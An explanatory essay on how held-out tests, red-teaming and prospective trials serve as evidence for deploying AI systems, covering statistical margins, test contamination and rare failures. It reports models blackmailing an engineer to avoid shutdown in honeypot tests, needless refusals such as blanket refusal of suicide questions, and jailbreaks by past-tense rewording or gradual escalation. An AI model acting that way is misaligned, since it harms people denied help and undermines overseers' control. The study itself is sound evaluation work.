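# Held-out tests, red-teaming and prospective trials as evidence for deploying AI systems

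## What counts as behavioural evidence, and what is it used to decide?

Behavioural evidence about an AI system comes only from what the system does when given inputs. A hospital gathers behavioural evidence when it puts five hundred patients' questions to a chatbot and marks the answers, whereas examining the chatbot's neural network to see how it arrives at an answer gives evidence about its internal workings. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), practically all useful safety assessment is currently behavioural because researchers do not yet understand the insides of these models well enough to judge their safety that way.

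A company uses this evidence to decide whether to release a product, a clinic whether to install it, and a regulator whether to license it. Each of these is an authorisation, meaning a decision to let given people use a given system for a given purpose under given conditions. A test result is not an authorisation, and the bodies that run tests are careful about the difference. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reported that the plan for ARIA, a testing programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that it is not a certification scheme. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took that name in February 2025, describes the science as too young for outside testers to certify any system as safe.

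### Authorisation concerns a whole system in a setting

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The product a patient uses also includes the company's standing instructions to the model, filters that block some requests and answers, and perhaps a search tool or access to medical records. Changing any of these, or the people who type into the product, can change the output.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a "scaffold", which is software that wraps a model and organises its work. The study ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), first directly and then inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a task into pieces, sends them to separate calls of the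 model and merges the results, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or roughly one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Much of this decline occurred because the splitting step tended to remove the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the model was working on a different question from the one on the test.

The averages also hid large differences between models. On identical questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A clinic that knew only the bare models' scores could not have predicted whether its own product would score higher or lower, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs to be tested separately. NIST already does this in ARIA, which tests applications rather than the models inside them.

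### Three ways to test an assistant for patients

For example, a patient describes their symptoms to an AI assistant, which suggests what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

Testers can start with a held-out test, which measures how the assistant does on typical cases that its developers kept out of training and development. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had doctors write ten new scenarios, so that no model could have been trained on them, and gave them to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options.

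Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. A red team testing a medical assistant might describe a stroke as a patient who plays down symptoms would, contradict itself halfway through, and then press for reassurance. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes that in earlier work, clinicians who red-teamed medical models found safety-critical errors that standard tests missed. When NIST (2025) had red-teamers test a meal-planning application, they scored a success if they got it to put a forbidden allergen into a recipe or to withhold food information that the user was entitled to. Withholding information is likewise a failure when a medical assistant refuses to discuss chest pain. Because red teams don't try to represent typical patients, their successes show that someone can make the system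 fail, but not how often it will fail.

A prospective trial is a study that researchers plan in advance to measure a system on new cases as they arise, often with real users. It shows what happens when people use the system. Bean and colleagues came close to running one. They registered their plan beforehand and randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use either one of the three models or whatever source they would normally use at home. The study was not a full prospective trial because the patients' illnesses were still invented. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the course of action and better on the conditions.

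The scenarios and the models were the same in both parts of the study, so the drop from 94.9% to about a third comes from having a person relay the information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the person's opening message left out part of the scenario. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and even then people often left it out of their final answer. These figures are dated because the models are now old, and newer ones may well ask better questions. But whichever model they use, patients often leave details out of their first message that a written case would include.

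The test with users is not always the harshest. In the example scores from NIST's pilot, where 10 is the worst possible, the meal planner did worst on a fixed list of prompts (6.3, against 3.4 with red-teamers and 2.8 with ordinary testers), while an application for discussing television without spoilers did worst with ordinary testers. The methods also differ in speed and coverage. At the AI Security Institute, automated tests took days and covered many scenarios, expert red-teaming covered fewer and usually tried each one once, and a round that included studies with human users could take several weeks. The institute therefore ran the automated tests first and moved to the more expensive methods if something looked worrying. This saves money, but the institute listed as an open problem the risk that an early test wrongly finds nothing and nobody looks further.

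### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's capabilities are the things it would usually succeed at if it tried, and its propensities are what it tends to do. An assistant may be capable of recognising a heart attack and still tend to agree with a patient who insists it is indigestion.

A model that does well on capability tests can still behave unsafely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than a hundred experts helped to write, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise reports that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how safely it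 behaves under pressure.

The distinction matters most when a test finds nothing. Suppose that testers hold a thousand ordinary conversations with the assistant and it never reveals another patient's records. This is useful evidence about how often ordinary conversations lead to a leak, since a leak in every hundredth conversation would almost certainly have shown up. It is very weak evidence about whether the assistant can leak at all, because an assistant that would give up the records to a determined attacker would most likely also have got through a thousand ordinary conversations without doing so. Kaur (2026) states this formally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*: when a behaviour is rare, testers are nearly as likely to see no sign of it in a system that has the ability as in one that lacks it, so seeing none barely changes the odds that the system has the ability,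 however many questions they ask. A single reproducible leak would almost settle whether the assistant can leak, but would provide little evidence of how often it will.

Failing to find a capability is informative when testers know that their method usually finds it in systems that have it. They seldom know this. Better prompts, extra training or new tools can bring out abilities that earlier testers missed, and the AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit the most that a motivated user might get out of a model.

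The points above concern abilities that people fear. For an ability that patients need, such as spotting a haemorrhage, the developer must instead show that the assistant has it. If the assistant never shows the ability, the developer cannot ask for approval on the ground that it may have it anyway.

### From a test to use

Anyone who cites a test to support approving a system is inferring how it will behave in conditions the test did not include. Kaur sets out three minimum requirements for that inference.

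A test needs enough trials to tell a real difference from luck, and the number needed rises steeply as the harm gets rarer. What counts as a trial also matters. Bean and colleagues collected 600 answers from each model working alone, but the answers covered only ten scenarios, so they are much better evidence about those ten illnesses than about medicine in general.

The test cases also have to represent the cases in use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. (The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to what attackers send.) A perfect score on unrepresentative cases can be misleading. An assistant that advises badly only when the opening message leaves something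 out would make no mistakes on the doctors' complete scenarios, however many were added. But with people who write like those in the 30 conversations, more than half of its first replies would be bad.

Kaur's remaining condition is that success must extend beyond the items in the test. A system can learn to handle a particular wording without having the property it was meant to test. Bengio and colleagues mention that attackers have got past models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In the patient study, two people sent a model very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. The model would have passed a test that contained only the first person's message.

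Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They trace the gap to several causes. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because multiple-choice questions let a model find the answer by a shortcut. Good scores do not carry over to real users; in one medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Nobody can anticipate every way a system might fail. Part of the gap also comes from what testers choose to examine. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with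 the system.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) and Kaur disagree about how much such tests can show. *The Benchmark Trap* calls many benchmarks largely useless, citing a review in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. Kaur thinks such verdicts go too far, because one can calculate how much evidence a given test provides about a given rate of harm. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kaur's calculation takes the scoring rule as given. *The Benchmark Trap* questions construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the property people say it measures, which a larger sample does not improve.

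### Necessary but not sufficient

The usual view is that passing tests is necessary but not sufficient for approval. This means little until someone specifies the test and the use being approved.

Any use of an AI system requires several properties. An assistant for patients, for example, has to know common illnesses, recognise emergencies, draw out what people forget to mention, and keep records private, among other things. If it fails a valid test of one of these, such as recognising emergencies, the regulator has a reason to refuse approval, however well it does on the rest. That reason applies only to the configuration and use tested, so the developer can repair the system or propose a narrower use, then test again.

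An assistant that passes has shown that it recognises emergencies under the conditions of the test. Passing doesn't show whether it meets the other requirements, or how it performs in untested conditions, such as another language or a much longer conversation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives an example from ophthalmology. In 2016 researchers showed that a system could grade stored images with high accuracy, measured against the judgement of specialists. The result was sound, but showing that the system could guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic still required separate evidence.

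A system does not need to pass a test of something its use does not require. Medical exam questions are a less clear case, because a medical assistant does need some medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues also gave their three models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, on the same illnesses as the scenarios. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how people fared with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. A very low exam score would still be a good reason to refuse an assistant, but above the pass mark, a higher score seems to have been almost useless to a regulator for predicting how patients would fare.

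A failed test deserves the same scrutiny as a passed one. Gringras found that a model which scored 90% on a benchmark for social bias could score 99% on the same questions once he removed the answer options and had another model judge the replies. A regulator who required 95% would reject the model on the first version of the test and approve it on the second. The regulator can't rely on either result until someone shows which version tracks the bias that users would encounter.

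## What does a score on held-out cases show?

A clinic that reads a test score wants to know how the system will do on patients who were not in the test. The score can help only if the developer kept the test cases out of training. A program that simply stores every training question and looks up its answer would get 100% on those questions and be useless on any others. Language models also memorise some of their training text, so a high score on training cases may reflect memory, ability or both.

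It is hard to keep test cases separate from training cases. If a hospital splits its scans at random, one of a patient's scans may go into training and another into the test, and the system can then do well by recognising the patient. Similarly, Tuesday is an easy test for a weather model trained on Monday and Wednesday. Hospitals therefore need to split their data by patient, and forecasters need to test their models on later years than those in the training data.

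### How far the score can be from the truth

A system's true accuracy is the share of cases it would get right if it met the whole population of interest, such as everyone who will consult a medical assistant next year. Its score is the share it gets right among n test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how likely the two are to differ by t or more:

probability of a gap of t or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

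Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin for 95% confidence, t = sqrt(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)). The logarithm, ln(40), is about 3.69. With 1,000 cases, dividing it by 2,000 gives 0.00184, and the square root is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. So if a system scores 90%, its true accuracy should lie between 85.7% and 94.3%. The 95% means that if testers drew many sets of 1,000 cases, no more than about one set in 20 would give a score more than 4.3 points from the true accuracy. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 100 cases the margin is 13.6 points, and with 10,000 it is 1.4.

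The formula does not depend on how the system works, so a regulator can apply it to a neural network that nobody understands. Because it is so general, its margin is rather wide. For a score of 90% on 1,000 cases, an exact calculation gives a narrower range of about 88% to 92%, and a test with no failures supports a still tighter bound. A cautious regulator who wants a true accuracy of at least 90% and relies on Hoeffding's margin would need to ask for a score of 94.3% on a test of that size. Whether 90% is good enough is a separate question. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check* that benchmarks feed into minimum standards but rarely define what counts as adequate for a given policy.

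The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which real tests often don't meet. One condition is that the cases are independent. If a test has 1,000 scans, ten from each of 100 patients, and the system tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test gives about as much information as 100 independent cases. The margin is then closer to 14 points than to 4.

For the margin of error to be valid, testers also have to draw the cases at random from the population of interest, and few do. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any questions picked at random from a defined range, and 12.3% consisted entirely of whatever data was easy to get. One can still calculate a margin for these tests, but it is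 unclear what population it refers to. The reviewers give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would do with larger numbers.

The guarantee also requires the developer to finish the system before seeing any test results. If the developer later updates the system, the score is for the old version.

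Even when all of this holds, the score is an average. If 50 of the 1,000 cases are strokes, the margin for strokes is 19 points, so a system with an excellent overall score could still miss a worrying share of them. Benchmark papers often leave out even basic statistics. In the review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest had to guess whether one model was better than another or had scored higher by chance.

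### Using the same test more than once

Few developers test a single system once. Suppose a company finishes 1,000 versions of its assistant, scores them all on the test set and publishes the best score. If each version has a 5% chance of a score outside the 4.3-point margin, about 50 of the scores will be that far off, and the best score is more likely than most to be one of them. The company can correct for this by dividing the 5% equally among the versions. The margin then becomes sqrt(ln(2 × 1,000/0.05)/(2n)), or about 7.3 points for 1,000 cases, and it covers all the scores at once, including the best one. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of versions, even a million versions would widen it only to 9.4 points.

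This works only if the company chose all the versions before it saw any scores. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 programs that answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and tests each one on the same 1,000 questions. Nearly all of them score between 45% and 55%. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, so that each is slightly better than chance on these questions, and combines them by majority vote. The combination will score about 79% on the test but 50% on new questions, because it still consists of coin tosses. The 7.3-point margin held for the original programs, but it doesn't apply to the combination, because the developer used the test results to build it.

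Hardly anyone does this on purpose. But a developer does a milder version of it by changing a setting, looking at the test score and keeping the change if the score went up. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list several such habits, including using the test to decide when to stop training. They also propose a remedy, the reusable holdout. The developer has full access to the training data but can reach the held-out cases only through a program called Thresholdout, which works like this:

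1. The developer submits a system, and the program works out its accuracy on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
2. The program compares the gap between the two with a threshold, such as 1 point, plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the held-out accuracy is close to it.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the system has overfitted, meaning that it does better on its training cases than on new ones (or, less often, the reverse). The program returns the held-out accuracy with noise added, and takes one unit off a fixed budget.
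5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

If the threshold is larger than ordinary chance fluctuations, the coin-tossing developer would mostly get back training scores, which contain no information about the held-out questions. The noise prevents any single held-out case from having much influence on a reply. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of systems the program can safely check grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as only a limited number of those systems overfit.

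However, to guarantee answers within 10 points for 1,000 systems with 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 1.7 million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. If the 1,000 systems were fixed in advance, about 530 cases would be enough. These are worst-case figures, and the method may well work with far fewer cases, but the theorem's guarantee wouldn't cover a hospital with 1,000 test cases.

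A less demanding defence is to tell the developer very little. Dwork and colleagues show that how well this works depends on how many different sequences of replies the developer could have received. Suppose an independent tester tells the developer only whether each version passed, and stops at the first pass. Until then the developer has heard only "fail", so it could have written down beforehand what it would submit after each failure. The versions therefore count as fixed in advance. For up to 20 versions, the margin on 1,000 cases is 5.8 points, provided that the developer learns nothing else about the test.

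In image recognition, at least, reusing test sets has done less damage than the coin-tossing example might suggest. By 2019 researchers had spent about a decade tuning image classifiers against two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and because the new set had 10,000 images, chance could explain only about 1 point of that drop.

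The models with the highest scores, mostly the later ones, tended to lose the least. One would expect the opposite if tuning to the old test had caused the drop, because the developers of the newest models had seen the most scores. The ranking hardly changed, and on ImageNet each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they varied how strongly human labellers had to agree on an image before it entered the test, average accuracy ranged from 12 points below the original level to 2 points above it. They could not rule out that reuse of the old test had contributed a similar amount to every model's drop.

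So two teams collected photographs in nearly the same way, yet a model that would reach a pass mark of 80% on one set would miss it on the other. The formula for the margin doesn't account for this difference, because it is based on the assumption that the testers drew their cases from the right population.

### When test questions leak into training

Developers usually trained image classifiers on photographs outside the test set, which they used only for scoring. Language models learn from text that companies collect from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers. The model may therefore have seen the test itself, which is a worse problem than tuning. The leak of test cases, or close copies of them, into training or development is called contamination.

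Leaked questions raise the score. If a model gets every leaked question right and 70% of the others, it will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76% when a fifth of the questions have leaked. If a tenth have leaked, it will score 73%, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 cases, so nobody would notice. Reusing material from older benchmarks adds to the risk, and 42.6% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean, Kearns and colleagues took at least some of their data from older ones.

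A developer can look for leaks by searching the training data for passages that match the test questions, though a search for matching words misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Some benchmark authors put a unique random string in their files, so that developers can filter the files out of the training data and anyone can check whether a model reproduces the string. But a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, so a negative result from these checks doesn't prove that the test is clean.

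Testers can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. The score may drop because the new questions are harder, as the ImageNet work showed, so it helps to include an older model that was finished before the original questions were published. If the older model falls from 60% to 55% and the suspect model from 90% to 75%, harder questions probably explain about 5 points of the suspect model's 15-point drop, which leaves about 10 for contamination or tuning.

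Developers can be mistaken about their own training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract pattern puzzles. A correction stated that the training data had also included the public test puzzles, and replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

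Private or freshly written questions work well against this kind of leak, and Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that Anthropic now recommends new and varied test data for safety tests. But the coin-tossing trick works just as well on private questions, since the developer needs only the scores. To test a model that runs on a company's own servers, testers have to send it the questions, which makes the test less private unless the company agrees not to keep them. Outsiders also can't check a private test for wrong answers or badly worded questions, and the test can still measure the wrong thing even if nobody has seen it.

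### Whether the score measures the right property

A held-out score estimates how often the system succeeds on questions like those in the test, under the test's own scoring rule. Using that score to support a claim about "reasoning" or "safety" requires construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues break the problem down using GSM8K, a benchmark designed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve school maths word problems, and the scoring rule requires an exact match to the answer. Someone could object to the definition of reasoning, the choice of word problems or the scoring rule.

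Only 53.4% of the papers in the review gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was claimed to measure. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required answers in a structured data format such as JSON, so a model could lose the mark for a correct answer in the wrong format. The reviewers recommend testing the formatting skill separately. Their percentages are approximate because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately, with an average of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review includes no benchmarks from after 2024.

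One way to check a score's validity is to see whether it correlates with other tests of the same property and not with tests of different ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 language models' answers to eight safety benchmarks, using the statistical methods with which exam designers estimate each question's difficulty and each candidate's level. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. If a score depends heavily on the first factor, a company could raise it by making its model refuse more, without improving the model's judgement.

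They also found that about ten questions, each chosen in light of the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several of the benchmarks. Testing this way takes much less computation. The result also suggests that the hundreds of other questions in those benchmarks add little new information.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. A refusal rate doesn't measure either of these. Anthropic's example, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, is a model that refuses every question about suicide. It could score very well on a refusal test, but it would fail every person in crisis who needed support or a referral to human help.

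The obvious fix is to count needless refusals as failures too. Anthropic recommends this in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for outside researchers. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis takes a similar approach. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a new index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse under common attacks. A clinic would still want to see the two error rates separately, because a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little can get the same combined score.

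Tests that consist of single prompts can also miss failures that emerge over several messages. People often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, and Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that a model that copes with the first message "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and the user's intent becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

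Even without escalation, single-prompt tests understate the chance of a bad reply in a long conversation. If a model has an independent 2% chance of replying badly to each message, the chance of at least one bad reply over ten messages is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. To test longer conversations, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user, responding to what the tested model writes, and fails the tested model if any reply is inappropriate. Scores depend on the length of the conversations, so they are comparable only when that length is the same.

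A test that looks only at a model's outputs can't measure some properties. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. Testers can check a model's answers for factual errors, but they need studies with people to learn whether people would believe the errors, and they have to look at the wider system in which people share information to learn whether the errors would spread. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment and asking what the testers measured and which claims that supports. A good score on a test that checks answers against a list of facts supports the claim that the model makes few factual errors on such questions, but not the much broader claim that it won't mislead the public.

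### Training for the test

A test can also lose its validity because of what the developer does next, even if no question leaks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in experiments at Anthropic. Models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Each test was a honeypot, which gave the model a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

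The researchers generated tens of thousands of new scenarios with a similar structure and trained the model on replies in which it passed up the opportunity to misbehave. With about 10,000 of these, the misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for holding back, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. On separate automated audits, which the training scenarios did not imitate, misbehaviour did not decline.

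The researchers had trained the model on new scenarios, not the test itself, so a search for leaked questions would have found nothing. The 1% score may have been quite an accurate estimate of how often the model would misbehave in honeypots of this type. But the researchers were using honeypots to judge how the model would behave more generally, and for that purpose the score had become misleading.

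In the same work, the researchers also trained a version on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This version reached the same honeypot score with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and it did better on an automated audit. Anyone who saw only the honeypot scores would have thought the two versions equally safe.

The audit is itself a test that Anthropic designed, and these experiments used older models. Still, the same thing seems to have happened in a released product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on honeypots of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on a fault is sensible when the fault is narrow, such as one known trick for getting round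 a model's safeguards. They call it risky for a broad fault, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when the company finds a way that a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around the failure and runs them on later models. Such tests help developers notice when a known fault returns. Because the cases come from known failures rather than a sample of ordinary use, the scores don't estimate how often models fail in use, and OpenAI bases deployment decisions on much broader evidence. A regulator who receives a good score on one of these tests should ask whether the developer has trained on similar cases, and should keep at least one relevant test that the developer has not trained towards.

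## How much does a test with no failures say about rare failures?

Many safety tests end without a failure. For example, a well-trained model may refuse all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. The developer then knows that the model doesn't often comply with such requests, but can't as easily tell whether it complies rarely enough, because a product with millions of users can do a lot of damage at a failure rate that 520 requests would probably not reveal.

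### The rule of three

Suppose a model's harm rate, the share of its uses that end in a harmful answer, is p. A single trial passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that 520 trials all pass is 0.5% if the harm rate is 1%, 59% if it is 0.1%, and 95% if it is 0.01%.

To get an upper limit on the harm rate, testers look for the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of just 5%:

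(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 trials it gives 0.58%, compared with an exact solution of 0.57%. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score, gives a margin of about 6 percentage points for a test of this size, so the rule of three is roughly ten times tighter.

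A harm rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 harms in a million similar uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, because the rule gives only an upper limit. To lower that limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials with no harms.

The limit holds with 95% confidence in the same sense as Hoeffding's margin. The chance that the rate is below 0.57% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.

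### How far a clean result should shift the odds

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence from a test separately from what people believed beforehand. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

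In an example from Kaur, an unsafe model has a harm rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.05%. The probability that the model causes no harm in 520 prompts is 0.999^520, or 0.594, if it is unsafe and 0.9995^520, or 0.771, if it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio is 0.594/0.771, or about 0.77. After 520 prompts without harm, a regulator who initially thought the two equally likely should lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%.

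The answer depends on which failure rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable rate is zero, an acceptable model is certain to produce a clean result, so the ratio is about 0.59 and the regulator's 50% falls to 37%. If the acceptable rate were 0.09%, the ratio would be 0.95 and the test would provide almost no evidence. Anyone who cites a clean result as evidence of safety therefore has to state both the acceptable and the unacceptable rate.

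If the acceptable rate stays at half the unsafe rate, the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds to a tenth is roughly 4.6 divided by the unsafe rate. A test for a harm that is ten times rarer therefore has to be ten times larger. The table gives the exact figures from Kaur's formula and the likelihood ratios for a test of 520 prompts.

| Harm rate if unsafe (half this if acceptable) | Ratio after no failures in 520 | Ratio after one failure in 520 | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds to a tenth |
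|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 |

Kaur reviewed eight public test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. For a harm that an unsafe model causes in 1% of cases, AdvBench is already big enough for the tenfold shift. At 0.1% the largest suite has less than half the prompts it would need, and at 0.01% it has less than a twentieth. Public suites of this size can therefore support useful claims about common harms, such as rude or biased answers to provocative questions, but not about harms that would be catastrophic even at one in 10,000. (How large a shift a regulator should demand depends on what a wrong approval would cost.)

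Larger tests help only up to a point. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a plausible limit for testers, and at a harm rate of 0.001%, even that many prompts without a failure wouldn't halve the odds. Companies with automated testing can run more, but writing a million prompts that really differ from one another is much harder. For harms this rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

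The table also shows that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At a rate of 0.2%, a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 1.7, while a single failure multiplies them by only 1.2. At 1%, one failure in 520 even counts in the model's favour, because an unsafe model would have failed about five times and an acceptable one two or three times. For a test of this size, the two results carry equal weight at a rate of about 0.13%.

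When harm is rarer than that, the single failure is the stronger evidence. Its ratio never goes above 2, because the unsafe model in these examples is only twice as harmful as the acceptable one.

### What counts as one trial

Like Hoeffding's margin, all these figures assume independent trials. Test developers often write a few dozen templates and produce a family of similar prompts from each, which raises the same problem as several scans of one patient. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it, which is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

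If AdvBench consisted of families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the divisor would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the 520 prompts would provide as much information as about 274 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the harm rate would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With families of 25, the 520 prompts would be equivalent to only about 153 independent ones.

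This adjustment is an approximation and can overcorrect when a test finds no failures. A more careful model, which Kaur also recommends, gives each family its own harm rate, drawn from a distribution of possible rates. For families of ten, that model gives a limit of about 0.8%. Under both methods, a correlation too weak to spot when reading the prompts makes the test noticeably less informative.

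Sampling several answers to each prompt raises the same problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's older model Claude 2. Testers drew 1,640 answers, five for each of 328 prompts, and four prompts produced at least one answer that was worse than a standard refusal. The estimated share of such prompts that would produce at least one bad answer in five is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive one answer at a time, and the card doesn't give the number of bad answers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate that users would face.

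Testers who check only one answer per prompt can miss many prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 openly harmful questions to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer per question, choosing the most likely word at each step, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge marked the answers, and with 10,000 answers per question, wrongly marking even a tiny share as harmful would inflate these numbers. Still, many of the questions that looked safe after one answer seem to have had a small chance of producing a harmful one.

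That chance also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A clean result on the original wording would have been correct, but almost no help in predicting how Phi-4 would respond to that rewrite.

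### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Designers of civil aircraft commonly work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Such a low limit makes sense for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this limit would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

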